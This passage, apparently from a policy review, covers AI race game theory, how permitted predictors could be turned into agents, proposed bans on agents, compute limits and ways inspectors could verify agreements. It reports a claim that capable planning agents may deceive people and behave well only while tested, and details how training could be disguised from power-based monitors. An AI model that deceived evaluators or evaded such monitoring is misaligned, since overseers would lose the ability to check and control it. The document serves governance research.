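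The model's assumptions make the teams quite reckless. No team can drop out, and even the most hostile team regards a disaster as no worse than losing. A government that thinks human extinction is far worse than a rival's victory would take fewer risks than the model predicts. The result is best read as a warning about how competition affects people who have already decided to build.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

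Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that each assumption used to justify a US race to superintelligence also makes racing dangerous, so people who favor the race on those grounds should oppose it. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

If a rival expects to lose the ability to defend itself, it has reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the work is finished, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. The rival has more reason to attack if it can't steal the research and keep up that way, which would leave the leader with little gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

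Even if the leader avoids a war, its AI system would have to improve extremely fast to overpower every other army and AI system, which leaves the least time to work out how to control it. If the leader does keep control, whoever commands the system could overpower the leader's own courts, parliament and army, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from dictatorship might become a dictatorship itself.

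These arguments are strongest if the advantage would be decisive. If it would be smaller, a rival has less reason to start a war and the leader has less to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the second point, arguing that a slight lead may not be enough to dominate anyone and that a long lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres.

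They use a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the scores matters, to show how their arguments change the game. In the case for racing, racing alone scores 4, joint restraint 3, racing together 2, and restraint while the other side races 0. They lower the score for racing together to 1 because of the risks of a race. They then lower racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring domination, and raise joint restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own, which makes the game a stag hunt.

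The first change alone wouldn't have produced one. With scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each side still does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Showing that a race would be terrible for everyone therefore gives no single participant a reason to stop. An opponent of racing also has to show that racing alone is worse than joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman try to show this with the three dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on gains from cooperation, and governments would have to be able to organise that cooperation.

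### The case for keeping a lead

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. The most serious case for keeping a lead is that, even if AI is dangerous, a rival will build it anyway, so standing aside leaves most of the danger in place and gives the rival the power as well. A careful country that is ahead can at least slow down when its systems become dangerous and use its most advanced models to study how to control them.

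Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of how a government might reach this conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it would consider just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will build superintelligence, even though doing so may destroy humanity.

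In the two-government game, suppose B is certain to build and the chance of disaster is 10%. A then scores −120 by standing aside. If A also builds and the rush raises the chance of disaster to r′, each scores −300r′. A therefore does better by joining unless the race raises the chance of disaster above 40%. Given these scores and a rival whose decision is final, a government that thinks a race would raise the chance from 10% to 20% should join.

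Opponents of racing mostly dispute that the rival's decision is final. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no actor is certain to race and that a country which starts racing gives its rival a reason to do the same. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they thought no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models. That description could quickly become outdated, and a government that wrongly relied on it would discover its mistake late.

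Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly that a country can influence its rival by other means, such as inspections, sanctions and threats. They also doubt that a leader would have time to slow down. They think a rival would refrain from attacking only if it believed it had a good chance of winning the race, and a race that close would leave no spare time for safety.

The case for a lead is also weak because it assumes that only the first system matters. If each builder's agents can cause a disaster separately, a second builder adds its own risk to the first. Two independent chances of 40% combine to 64%, and at that level a race is worse for A than standing aside. With the scores used above, A does best to refrain, whatever B does, once each project's risk exceeds one third. The argument for keeping a lead is therefore weakest for people who think that agents are very dangerous and that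 a friendly system couldn't contain a hostile one.

### When the number of actors grows

Even if the two leading powers trust each other, others may be able to build. If each of n actors defects independently with probability p, the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of actors | Each defects with probability 1% | Each defects with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
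| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any defection below 5% among 100 actors, each actor's chance of defecting would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,000. The risk also grows with time, as it does with the number of actors. If five actors each have a 1% chance of defecting in any given year, the chance that at least one defects within 20 years is also 63%.

The formula is a rough guide because actors don't decide independently. If they all respond to the same events, they will tend to defect at the same time. For a given p, this makes it less likely that anyone defects, but if one actor does, others probably will too. One country's defection may also prompt others to defect. n should count only the actors who could build the forbidden agents, and that number depends on how much money, skill and hardware the agents require.

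A larger n can also make actors build even if they would prefer to comply. In the stag hunt with a 40% chance of disaster, A would refrain as long as it thought a rival was less than 50% likely to build. With four rivals who each have a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that any of them builds is about 4%, and A can refrain with some confidence. With 99 such rivals, the chance is 63%, and A would build if its limit stayed at 50%.

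In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues more bleakly that AI developers gain by defecting whatever the others do, and that coordination on AI is structurally harder than nuclear arms control was. He cites an older result by the economist Thomas Schelling that the temptation to defect grows with the number of players, since each one's restraint makes less difference. His claim that defecting is always better can't settle the dispute with the stag-hunt argument, because that claim is the point in dispute, but Schelling's result holds in either game.

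### The most optimistic judge decides

Even well-meaning actors can defect. Suppose several laboratories all want what is best for humanity, and each could build a powerful agent on its own. Each will build one if it estimates that the benefits would outweigh the harms. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but one high estimate is enough for an agent to be built. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. When any member of a group can act for all, the most optimistic member effectively makes the decision, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

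Suppose building would do 100 units of net harm, and each laboratory's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100. A single laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it should build. If five laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

For the same reason, an agreement can't rely on its members' average belief. Suppose five builders put the chance of disaster at 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 50%. The average is 26%, and under the compliance condition with G at 100 and L at 400, a builder with that belief would refrain even without inspectors. But with a penalty of 40, the builder who puts the risk at 5% would refrain only if the chance of being stopped exceeded 67%. Inspectors must be good enough to deter the most confident builder who has the means to build.

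Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should give weight to others' decisions not to act. They could also share their evidence or agree to abide by a collective decision. If the five laboratories in the example each voted and built only if a majority agreed, the chance of wrongly building would fall from 58% to about 3%. These methods work only for people who want the best for everyone and accept that they may be wrong, so a vote doesn't bind someone who builds for profit or military power.

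If the voting rule let any member veto a project, the most pessimistic member would decide for everyone, and the group would sometimes forgo agents that were safe and useful.

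## How easily a permitted AI system becomes an agent

If an agreement banned agents but allowed strong non-agentic AI, anyone with a permitted system would be close to having a forbidden one. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to build a bomb, starting from what an agreement permits. Much of that time is spent enriching uranium, which takes a large plant. A permitted AI system already has the parts that are hardest to make, its knowledge and its ability to reason, so a defector would only have to add a goal and a way of acting.

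### Adding a loop

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what to do next to reach some goal, does what it suggests, reports what happened and asks again. If ordinary software takes over the user's steps, the software and Scientist AI together work as an agent, and nobody has to be present.

Developers call such software scaffolding. It adds affordances and a goal to the intelligence that the AI system supplies. Scientist AI has no lasting goals of its own, but the combined system can still pursue one if the scaffolding repeats it with every question. The same is true of a language model that has only learned to continue human text, because if every prompt states a goal, the model writes roughly what a person with that goal might have written.

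Bengio and colleagues add that a user could do this by accident. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes one way it could happen. Someone asks a planning tool for the best plan using the resources they have, which include the tool itself. For almost any goal, a very good plan would be to put the tool in charge, or to consult it so often that it is effectively in charge. Commenters objected that a route planner gives a route and then stops. The author replied that stopping after the plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. The argument applies most directly to tools that search for plans. A system that only estimates whether a given plan would work is safer, but a user can turn it into a search by having it score a thousand plans and following the best one.

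The newer design, from 2026, includes scaffolding from the start. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into this code, which people can read and audit. The predictor estimates the harm each output could do, and the scaffolding withholds the output if the estimate is too high. This protects people from mistakes by an honest operator, but an operator who controls the computer can replace the scaffolding and leave out the check. The resulting agent might still be less likely than today's agents to develop goals that nobody set, because its goal comes from the user. But it could cause harm if the user stated the goal badly or intended harm.

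Scaffolding can take little computation to run. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven scaffolding programs with five language models on one software task. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters completed the task using about 17,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The loop can also greatly improve results. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems write small, fast programs for AI chips. A system that could run and debug its own code reached 87% accuracy, 27 percentage points more than a fixed routine that fed error messages back to the model. The comparison changed several parts of the scaffolding at once, so the loop may not explain the whole difference. Neither experiment shows how well a pure predictor would do, because developers train most commercial models to follow instructions before release.

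### Training toward goals

A defector who wants a better agent can train the permitted system further by rewarding it for completing tasks. This takes more resources than adding a loop. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes such training for a coding agent. Each batch contained 1,024 attempts (64 at each of 16 problems) of up to 200 turns each, so one batch could involve more than 200,000 turns. The developers also needed working software environments where the agent could test its changes.

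A defector may not need recordings of a better agent to train its own. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) found that a coding agent did best when reinforcement learning started straight away. Training it first on recorded examples helped early on but limited how far it could improve.

The cost of turning a predictor into an agent depends on how much reinforcement learning the agent needs. Barak estimates that prediction accounts for 99.9% of the training computation for models like GPT-3.5. At that ratio, a predictor that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train would need about 5 × 10^23 more to become an agent. This would cost about $700,000 if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning. If a strong agent needed a fifth as much computation as the original predictor, it would cost about $140 million. A small group could perhaps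 raise $700,000, but the higher cost would limit this route to companies and states.

Some permitted training may already build agentic skills. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also reports that reinforcement learning in a fixed routine, where the model doesn't control the steps, made the model better at agentic tasks. If an agreement allowed this kind of training for non-agentic products, developers could build many of an agent's skills without breaking the rules. Scientist AI's ban on rewarding a system for what happens in the world would prevent much of this training, but it wouldn't prevent developers from running the system in a loop.

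### The planning overhang

Permitted systems would keep improving under a ban on agents, which could create a "planning overhang". After people had spent ten years improving non-agentic planners and forecasters, the first defector could connect an agent to all of them at once. If people built agents early instead, the first ones would plan badly, and people could learn from their failures while the damage was small. The name comes from "hardware overhang", a stock of computer chips that a new kind of AI system could use as soon as someone invents it.

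Small improvements in accuracy can matter a great deal to an agent, because its errors accumulate. If each step of a plan succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that n steps all succeed is

p^n

A 100-step plan works 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of succeeding, and 90% of the time if each step has a 99.9% chance. A person who checks each answer gains less from the same improvement, since they would have caught some of the errors anyway. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but better predictors should still help unsupervised systems most on long tasks.

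The usual reply is that those who comply have the same tools and have had them for longer. They can use these tools to repair software, prepare vaccines and look for defectors. If better tools doubled what both sides could do, the defector would be no further ahead.

But the two sides may not gain equally. As the earlier example showed, a defector who drops human review gains more from a faster AI system than someone who keeps it. Better tools therefore increase a defector's lead, though mainly in work done entirely on computers. The reply is most convincing for defences that people can finish before anyone defects, such as fixing known software flaws.

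One proposal is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents arrive while the tools they can use are still weak, but this would abandon the strategy of avoiding agents. A ban only on agents above a capability ceiling is less vulnerable to the overhang than a complete ban, because people would keep the experience they already have with weaker agents. There would still be a gap between the strongest tool and the strongest agent that the rules allow. Governments could narrow it by limiting tools as well, but they would lose some of the scientific and medical benefits that make avoiding agents attractive.

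### Where to draw the line

Any ban needs a definition of a forbidden agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which path the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
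| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and which step comes next |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It argues that nobody should develop them, because a system with that freedom could override human control.

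These levels describe the program around the model, which a programmer can change quickly. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with a loop in which the model's output determines whether the program takes another step. The levels don't measure capability, so a weak model that runs a short script it has written ranks above a far more capable one that plans for a year with a fixed set of tools.

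Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, draw the line elsewhere in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people, and that tests are unlikely to reveal the deception because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over.

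In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. He suggested judging capability by a list of dangerous skills and an estimate of the computation and training needed to produce them. He called computation a crude measure and expected the rule to catch some harmless systems.

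Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks they will be about as competent as a person. But the 2025 Scientist AI paper, which he co-wrote, warns that even an imitator could surpass people if many copies of it exchanged information quickly. Cohen also accepted in the interview that someone might retrain an imitator to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, so an exempt system would give a defector a good starting point.

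Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if people know that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, they can allow T. Regulators wouldn't have to judge the state of the world after each action. The rule would also cover agents whose ability comes from long reasoning at run time, which limits on training computation can miss. But the proposal depends on knowing when a longer sequence is similar enough to those already known to be safe, and many small extensions could add up to a large one.

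Three systems show how these lines differ. A customer-service bot looks up orders and issues small refunds. A coding agent takes a bug report, then edits and tests software for several hours. An automated researcher plans and runs AI experiments for months.

| Proposed line | Customer-service bot | Coding agent | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues: no unconstrained writing and running of code | Allowed | Forbidden unless confined | Forbidden unless confined |
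| Cohen and colleagues: no sufficiently capable long-term planners | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden if capable enough |
| Osogami: no long sequences of actions without a person | Allowed | Depends on the limit | Forbidden unless people intervene often |

The bot is the easy case, although a company could give a more capable version a long-term goal by training it to maximise each customer's spending over ten years. The automated researcher is close to what Cohen and colleagues fear. But under Mitchell and colleagues' line, a developer could keep it legal by letting it choose from a fixed menu of experiments, even if it planned them over many months.

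The coding agent is the hardest case. A rule against running new code would cover products that many businesses already use, unless a restricted computer environment counts as a sufficient constraint. Under Cohen and colleagues' rule, the answer depends on whether several hours is a long time and on how capable the underlying model is. The training method doesn't settle the question, since Cohen said that even chatbots trained on human feedback are technically reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones.

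A coding agent can also become an automated researcher without any change to its software, if its user tells it to improve an AI model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and help. The paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A researcher who approves a thousand changes with one click follows the rule as written but has little control over the changes. Osogami's limit has the same problem, since a company could have someone press a button after every hundredth action.

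Cohen and colleagues' definition fits the danger best, because it combines capability with long-term goals. Scientist AI, a permitted predictor, falls outside the definition because it isn't designed to prefer one plan over another, but scaffolding that has it score several long-term plans and then carries out the best one would meet it. A ban would therefore have to cover connecting permitted parts as well as training forbidden models, and inspectors would have to look at how people use a system.

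### Who could convert a system

A company that offers a predictor only through its own servers can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. But the company can also turn the predictor into an agent, as can a government that seizes it or a thief who copies its weights. If the predictor is open-weight, users can run it themselves, and nobody can refuse their requests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If permitted predictors followed the same pattern, a small group could start converting a model as good as today's best into an agent in about four months, without training one from scratch. Many more groups could then defect, which would raise the chance that at least one does.

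The four-month lag reflects current practice, and rules could change it. It would grow if developers stopped publishing their strongest models, or if open-weight developers had less access to the outputs of closed models. The think tank CFG has called for banning the open release of models trained with 10^25 operations or more, and for banning long-term planning agents until developers prove them safe. A ban on release couldn't undo the release of models that are already public, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024 and which took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train by Osogami's estimate.

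Hardware limits what a group can do with published parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model in the scaffolding comparison would fit on one good graphics card if compressed to half a byte per parameter, or about 14 gigabytes. A leading model may need a rack of expensive chips, and running many copies for months costs far more than running one for an afternoon. A small group could therefore turn a strong model into an agent quickly but might not be able to use it on a large scale.

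### How long a compute limit lasts

If nobody publishes or leaks a suitable model, a defector has to train one. Limits on computation can make that difficult, but they weaken as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need only L operations after

t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

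years. Estimates of g run from about 3 to 60. They depend partly on what counts as progress: a figure for better ways to train a model from scratch will be lower than one that also includes better data and learning from the outputs of stronger models.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 5 × 10^26 operations today. The table shows how long it would take for 5 × 10^24 operations to be enough, and how long a limit would last if governments set it at a tenth of today's requirement.

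| Efficiency gain per year | Until 5 × 10^24 operations are enough | Life of a limit with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 7 months |

Performing 5 × 10^26 operations would take 100,000 of the chips in the cost example about 145 days. For 5 × 10^24 operations, 1,000 chips would take the same time, which would make the project much cheaper and easier to hide.

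Nobody knows whether the highest rates of progress can last for several years. An agreement might slow progress by stopping the large experiments that test new methods, but permitted AI systems might speed it up by helping with the research. A limit on training does not cover the reasoning an agent does while it runs, and it could also miss someone who adds a loop, or a small amount of training, to a model another developer trained legally.

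Governments could keep lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit that started there would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after three years to keep the same margin, which is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 5 × 10^22, and the agreement would then cover a good deal of ordinary research.

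## What inspectors could check, and how reliably

Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither figure shows whether an AI system is an agent. That depends on how developers trained the system and what its users have connected it to. The same data centre could be answering chemistry questions or running thousands of agents. The parties to an agreement to forgo agents therefore have to rely on measurements of scale, which inspectors can make fairly well, or find a way to check directly whether a system is an agent.

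Each of the three parts of agency leaves its own kind of evidence:

| Part of agency | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Chips, electricity and the computation used for training | Methods that need less computation, or a capable model copied from someone else |
| Goal-directedness | Training code and data, including what the training rewarded | A goal that a user writes into the prompt |
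| Affordances | Deployment records, such as which tools a system can use and how often a person approves its actions | Copies running elsewhere, or outside software that carries out the system's suggestions |

The checks become more intrusive further down the table. An inspector can count chips without learning what a company does with them, but has to examine the company's most valuable secrets to find out what the training rewarded. Checking affordances may require looking at what customers ask an AI system to do.

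### Four things to verify

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out how rival governments could check each other's large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of leading chips for several months. Organisations would declare their large clusters of chips and what they use them for, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would verify that the declared uses follow the rules, and then that there are no undeclared uses.

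Suppose a company declares that it trained a predictor. Inspectors need to know that this is what it did. They could choose stretches of the training run at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and see whether the results roughly match. If a share f of the stretches is false, and repeating a false one always exposes it, then k checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 300 checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch if 1% of the stretches are false, but only a 3% chance if 0.01% are. Raising the second chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. A company might also invent records that pass a partial re-run, and researchers are still working on tests that would expose them.

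An accurate declaration can still describe something forbidden, so inspectors must also test the declared model, data and code against the rules. This step could address agency directly. If an agreement adopted Scientist AI's ban on rewarding a system for what happens in the world after it answers, inspectors could read the training code to see where the rewards came from. A rule against sufficiently capable long-term planners would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge how capable a model was and how far ahead it planned. Baker and colleagues leave it to others to write such rules and note that existing tests of AI risks are limited.

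A company could also declare one job honestly and run another beside it. To rule this out at a known data centre, inspectors would use compute accounting, which compares the chip time the declared jobs needed with the time available. They would only need to show that there wasn't enough spare capacity for a hidden job, not identify it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends finding undeclared clusters by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a government can disguise a data centre or spread a training run over several small ones. Inspectors could start by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for, because someone has to trace them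 after the sale.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that infrared satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could build underground or underwater.

A violator can cheat in whichever way these four checks are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a careful violator would hide a cluster and have about a 30% chance of being caught. That may be too low to deter a confident builder.

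### Evidence from inside the data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so one layer might detect a violation that another missed.

The on-chip layer uses security features built into AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved system software, and that software could record what the chip does. The chip could then produce a signed certificate showing which code and data went into a model, or which model gave a particular answer. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other the model or the test questions. Governments could also require chips that will not run forbidden work.

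This layer gives the most direct view of code and data, so it would be the most useful for checking agency. Some of the technology exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might also have to trust chips from suppliers it considers hostile.

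Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone and add to existing data centres. A tap records a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the traffic that the declared work should produce. The comparison works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key. Taps between servers also miss data that moves between chips inside a server, and engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware to capture all of it.

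*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would collect a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and doesn't address undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a related idea, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip that could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

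### Measuring chips from outside

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. An operator can falsify readings from its own software, but would find it harder to falsify readings from a meter that the inspectors own and guard. Baker and colleagues propose re-running declared work to confirm that it was real, and using the sensors to check whether the chips had done anything else.

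In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described attempts to identify a chip's work as unproven against deliberate evasion. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) have since begun to test this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings while it trained or ran one of 17 language models, or did one of 25 other jobs. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters.

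Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector trained without examples of the disguise being tested recognised three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary use with light fine-tuning, which changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The detector caught this one between 48% and 88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule specifically for detecting the update, which raised the rate to at least 98%. Light fine-tuning can push a predictor towards agency with few resources, so the detector did worst on a case that matters a great deal to the avoidance strategy.

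*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else, so nobody had to predict how a cheat would behave. On one H200 GPU, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

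The method needs a reference recording of permitted work that contains no training. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording and keep testing the detector with hidden training of their own. The test also used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. It produced one false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate. But if each of 145,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get about 16,500 an hour, so they would need some way to combine readings before investigating.

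A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the data centre's power draw. In five-minute recordings, the paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day. In small-scale trials, training with that disguise needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

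This is encouraging for rules about large training runs, though the researchers did not have data from a real facility. The simulated run accounted for 90% of the peak power used for AI work, so the result doesn't show that a meter could detect a small forbidden run next to a much larger permitted one.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much work chips have done. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format and even on the values being multiplied, so one reading could reflect a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a reading leaves possible. Let h be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work uses. For the Nvidia A100 chips they measured, the most hidden work that a power reading can't exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the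 smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression comes from uncertainty about energy, which grows with the amount of declared work. The second is the chip's unused capacity, doubled because hidden work could use a number format that runs twice as fast. Both equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. In this worst case, the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total in its declared format.

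That figure is a cautious upper limit, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and memory use, and make further assumptions about the hidden work and the power the chip uses for other purposes. Inspectors do not yet have a way to observe the clock speed independently, and without one the limit stays close to 1.

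None of these experiments tested whether inspectors could distinguish an agent from a chatbot. In Kimpson's test, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. An agent also reads prompts and generates text, so his detector would probably not flag a declared model running in an agent loop.

### What employees and spies could reveal

People can report what a system is for, which a power meter can't measure. An engineer who has spent six months training a model to run a company knows that it is an agent, even if it was declared as something else. Baker and colleagues therefore include three layers of verification that depend mainly on people. These layers need little new technology, so governments could introduce them fairly quickly.

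A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly and report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. The real chances could be much lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

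Inspectors could also interview employees, who might reveal a violation by accident if their accounts didn't match. But a small, well-prepared team might lie successfully. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's cooperation, by recruiting sources, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But other countries may find it hard to check these agencies' claims, and those without strong agencies of their own would have to rely on a major power's word.

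All three layers become weaker if AI systems take over the work of engineers. A project that once needed hundreds of people might need only a few managers and technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI engineers to report violations too, but a violator could remove that training. The few people who removed it could still blow the whistle themselves.

### How small a conversion can be

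The predictor in the earlier cost example took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, on chips that each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 8.64 × 10^6 seconds in 100 days, so a training run of that length needs

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000 chips

Turning the predictor into an agent takes far fewer. The table uses the cheap and expensive cases from the same example, with a stage of 1% between them:

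| Stage | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training the predictor | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |
| Agent training, 20% as much | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Agent training, 1% as much | 5 × 10^24 | 1,450 |
| Agent training, 0.1% as much | 5 × 10^23 | 145 |

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips working for months, so 1,450 chips would be near its lower edge and 145 would be well below it. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, the original run would need 145 megawatts and the 1% stage about 1.5 megawatts. A smaller project also employs fewer people who might reveal it and can be supplied with fewer missing chips. All these numbers will fall as training becomes more efficient.

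The owner of a declared data centre could complete the 1% stage without any missing chips, since the 145,000 chips that trained the predictor could do it in a single day. To rule this out by compute accounting, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time over the 100 days. Even the most favourable limit from the A100 measurements, 0.059, is too loose for this. If it applied to the whole data centre, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, it would allow as much hidden work as about 8,500 chips could do, enough to finish the 1% stage in about 17 days.

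Scher and Thiergart suggest another way to prevent large training runs. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code.

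This would work well against a run that needs 145,000 chips. But one group of 128 chips could complete the 0.1% stage by itself in about 113 days, if the model fit on them. The arrangement also deliberately allows inference, which is all an agent needs once it has been built.

If a defector only adds a loop to a finished predictor, there is no training to detect. The loop can run on an ordinary computer in another country. From inside the data centre, its queries might look like those of any busy customer. The provider could learn more from its records, such as whether an account sent requests every few seconds for the best next step towards the same goal. But a chemist with a long series of questions might produce a similar record, and a company that wanted to defect could alter or delete its own records.

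Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. They expect analog sensors to miss such use because it could fit within the margin of error, and they doubt that people-based methods would be reliable when so few people need to know about it. Only on-chip features and network taps might work, by making sure that every copy of a model stays on monitored chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose securing a model so well that its parameters can't leave the data centre, and then watching that data centre closely.

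This could work for a closed model but not for one that is already public, because people can run a public model on hardware that no scheme tracks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

### How verification could be abused

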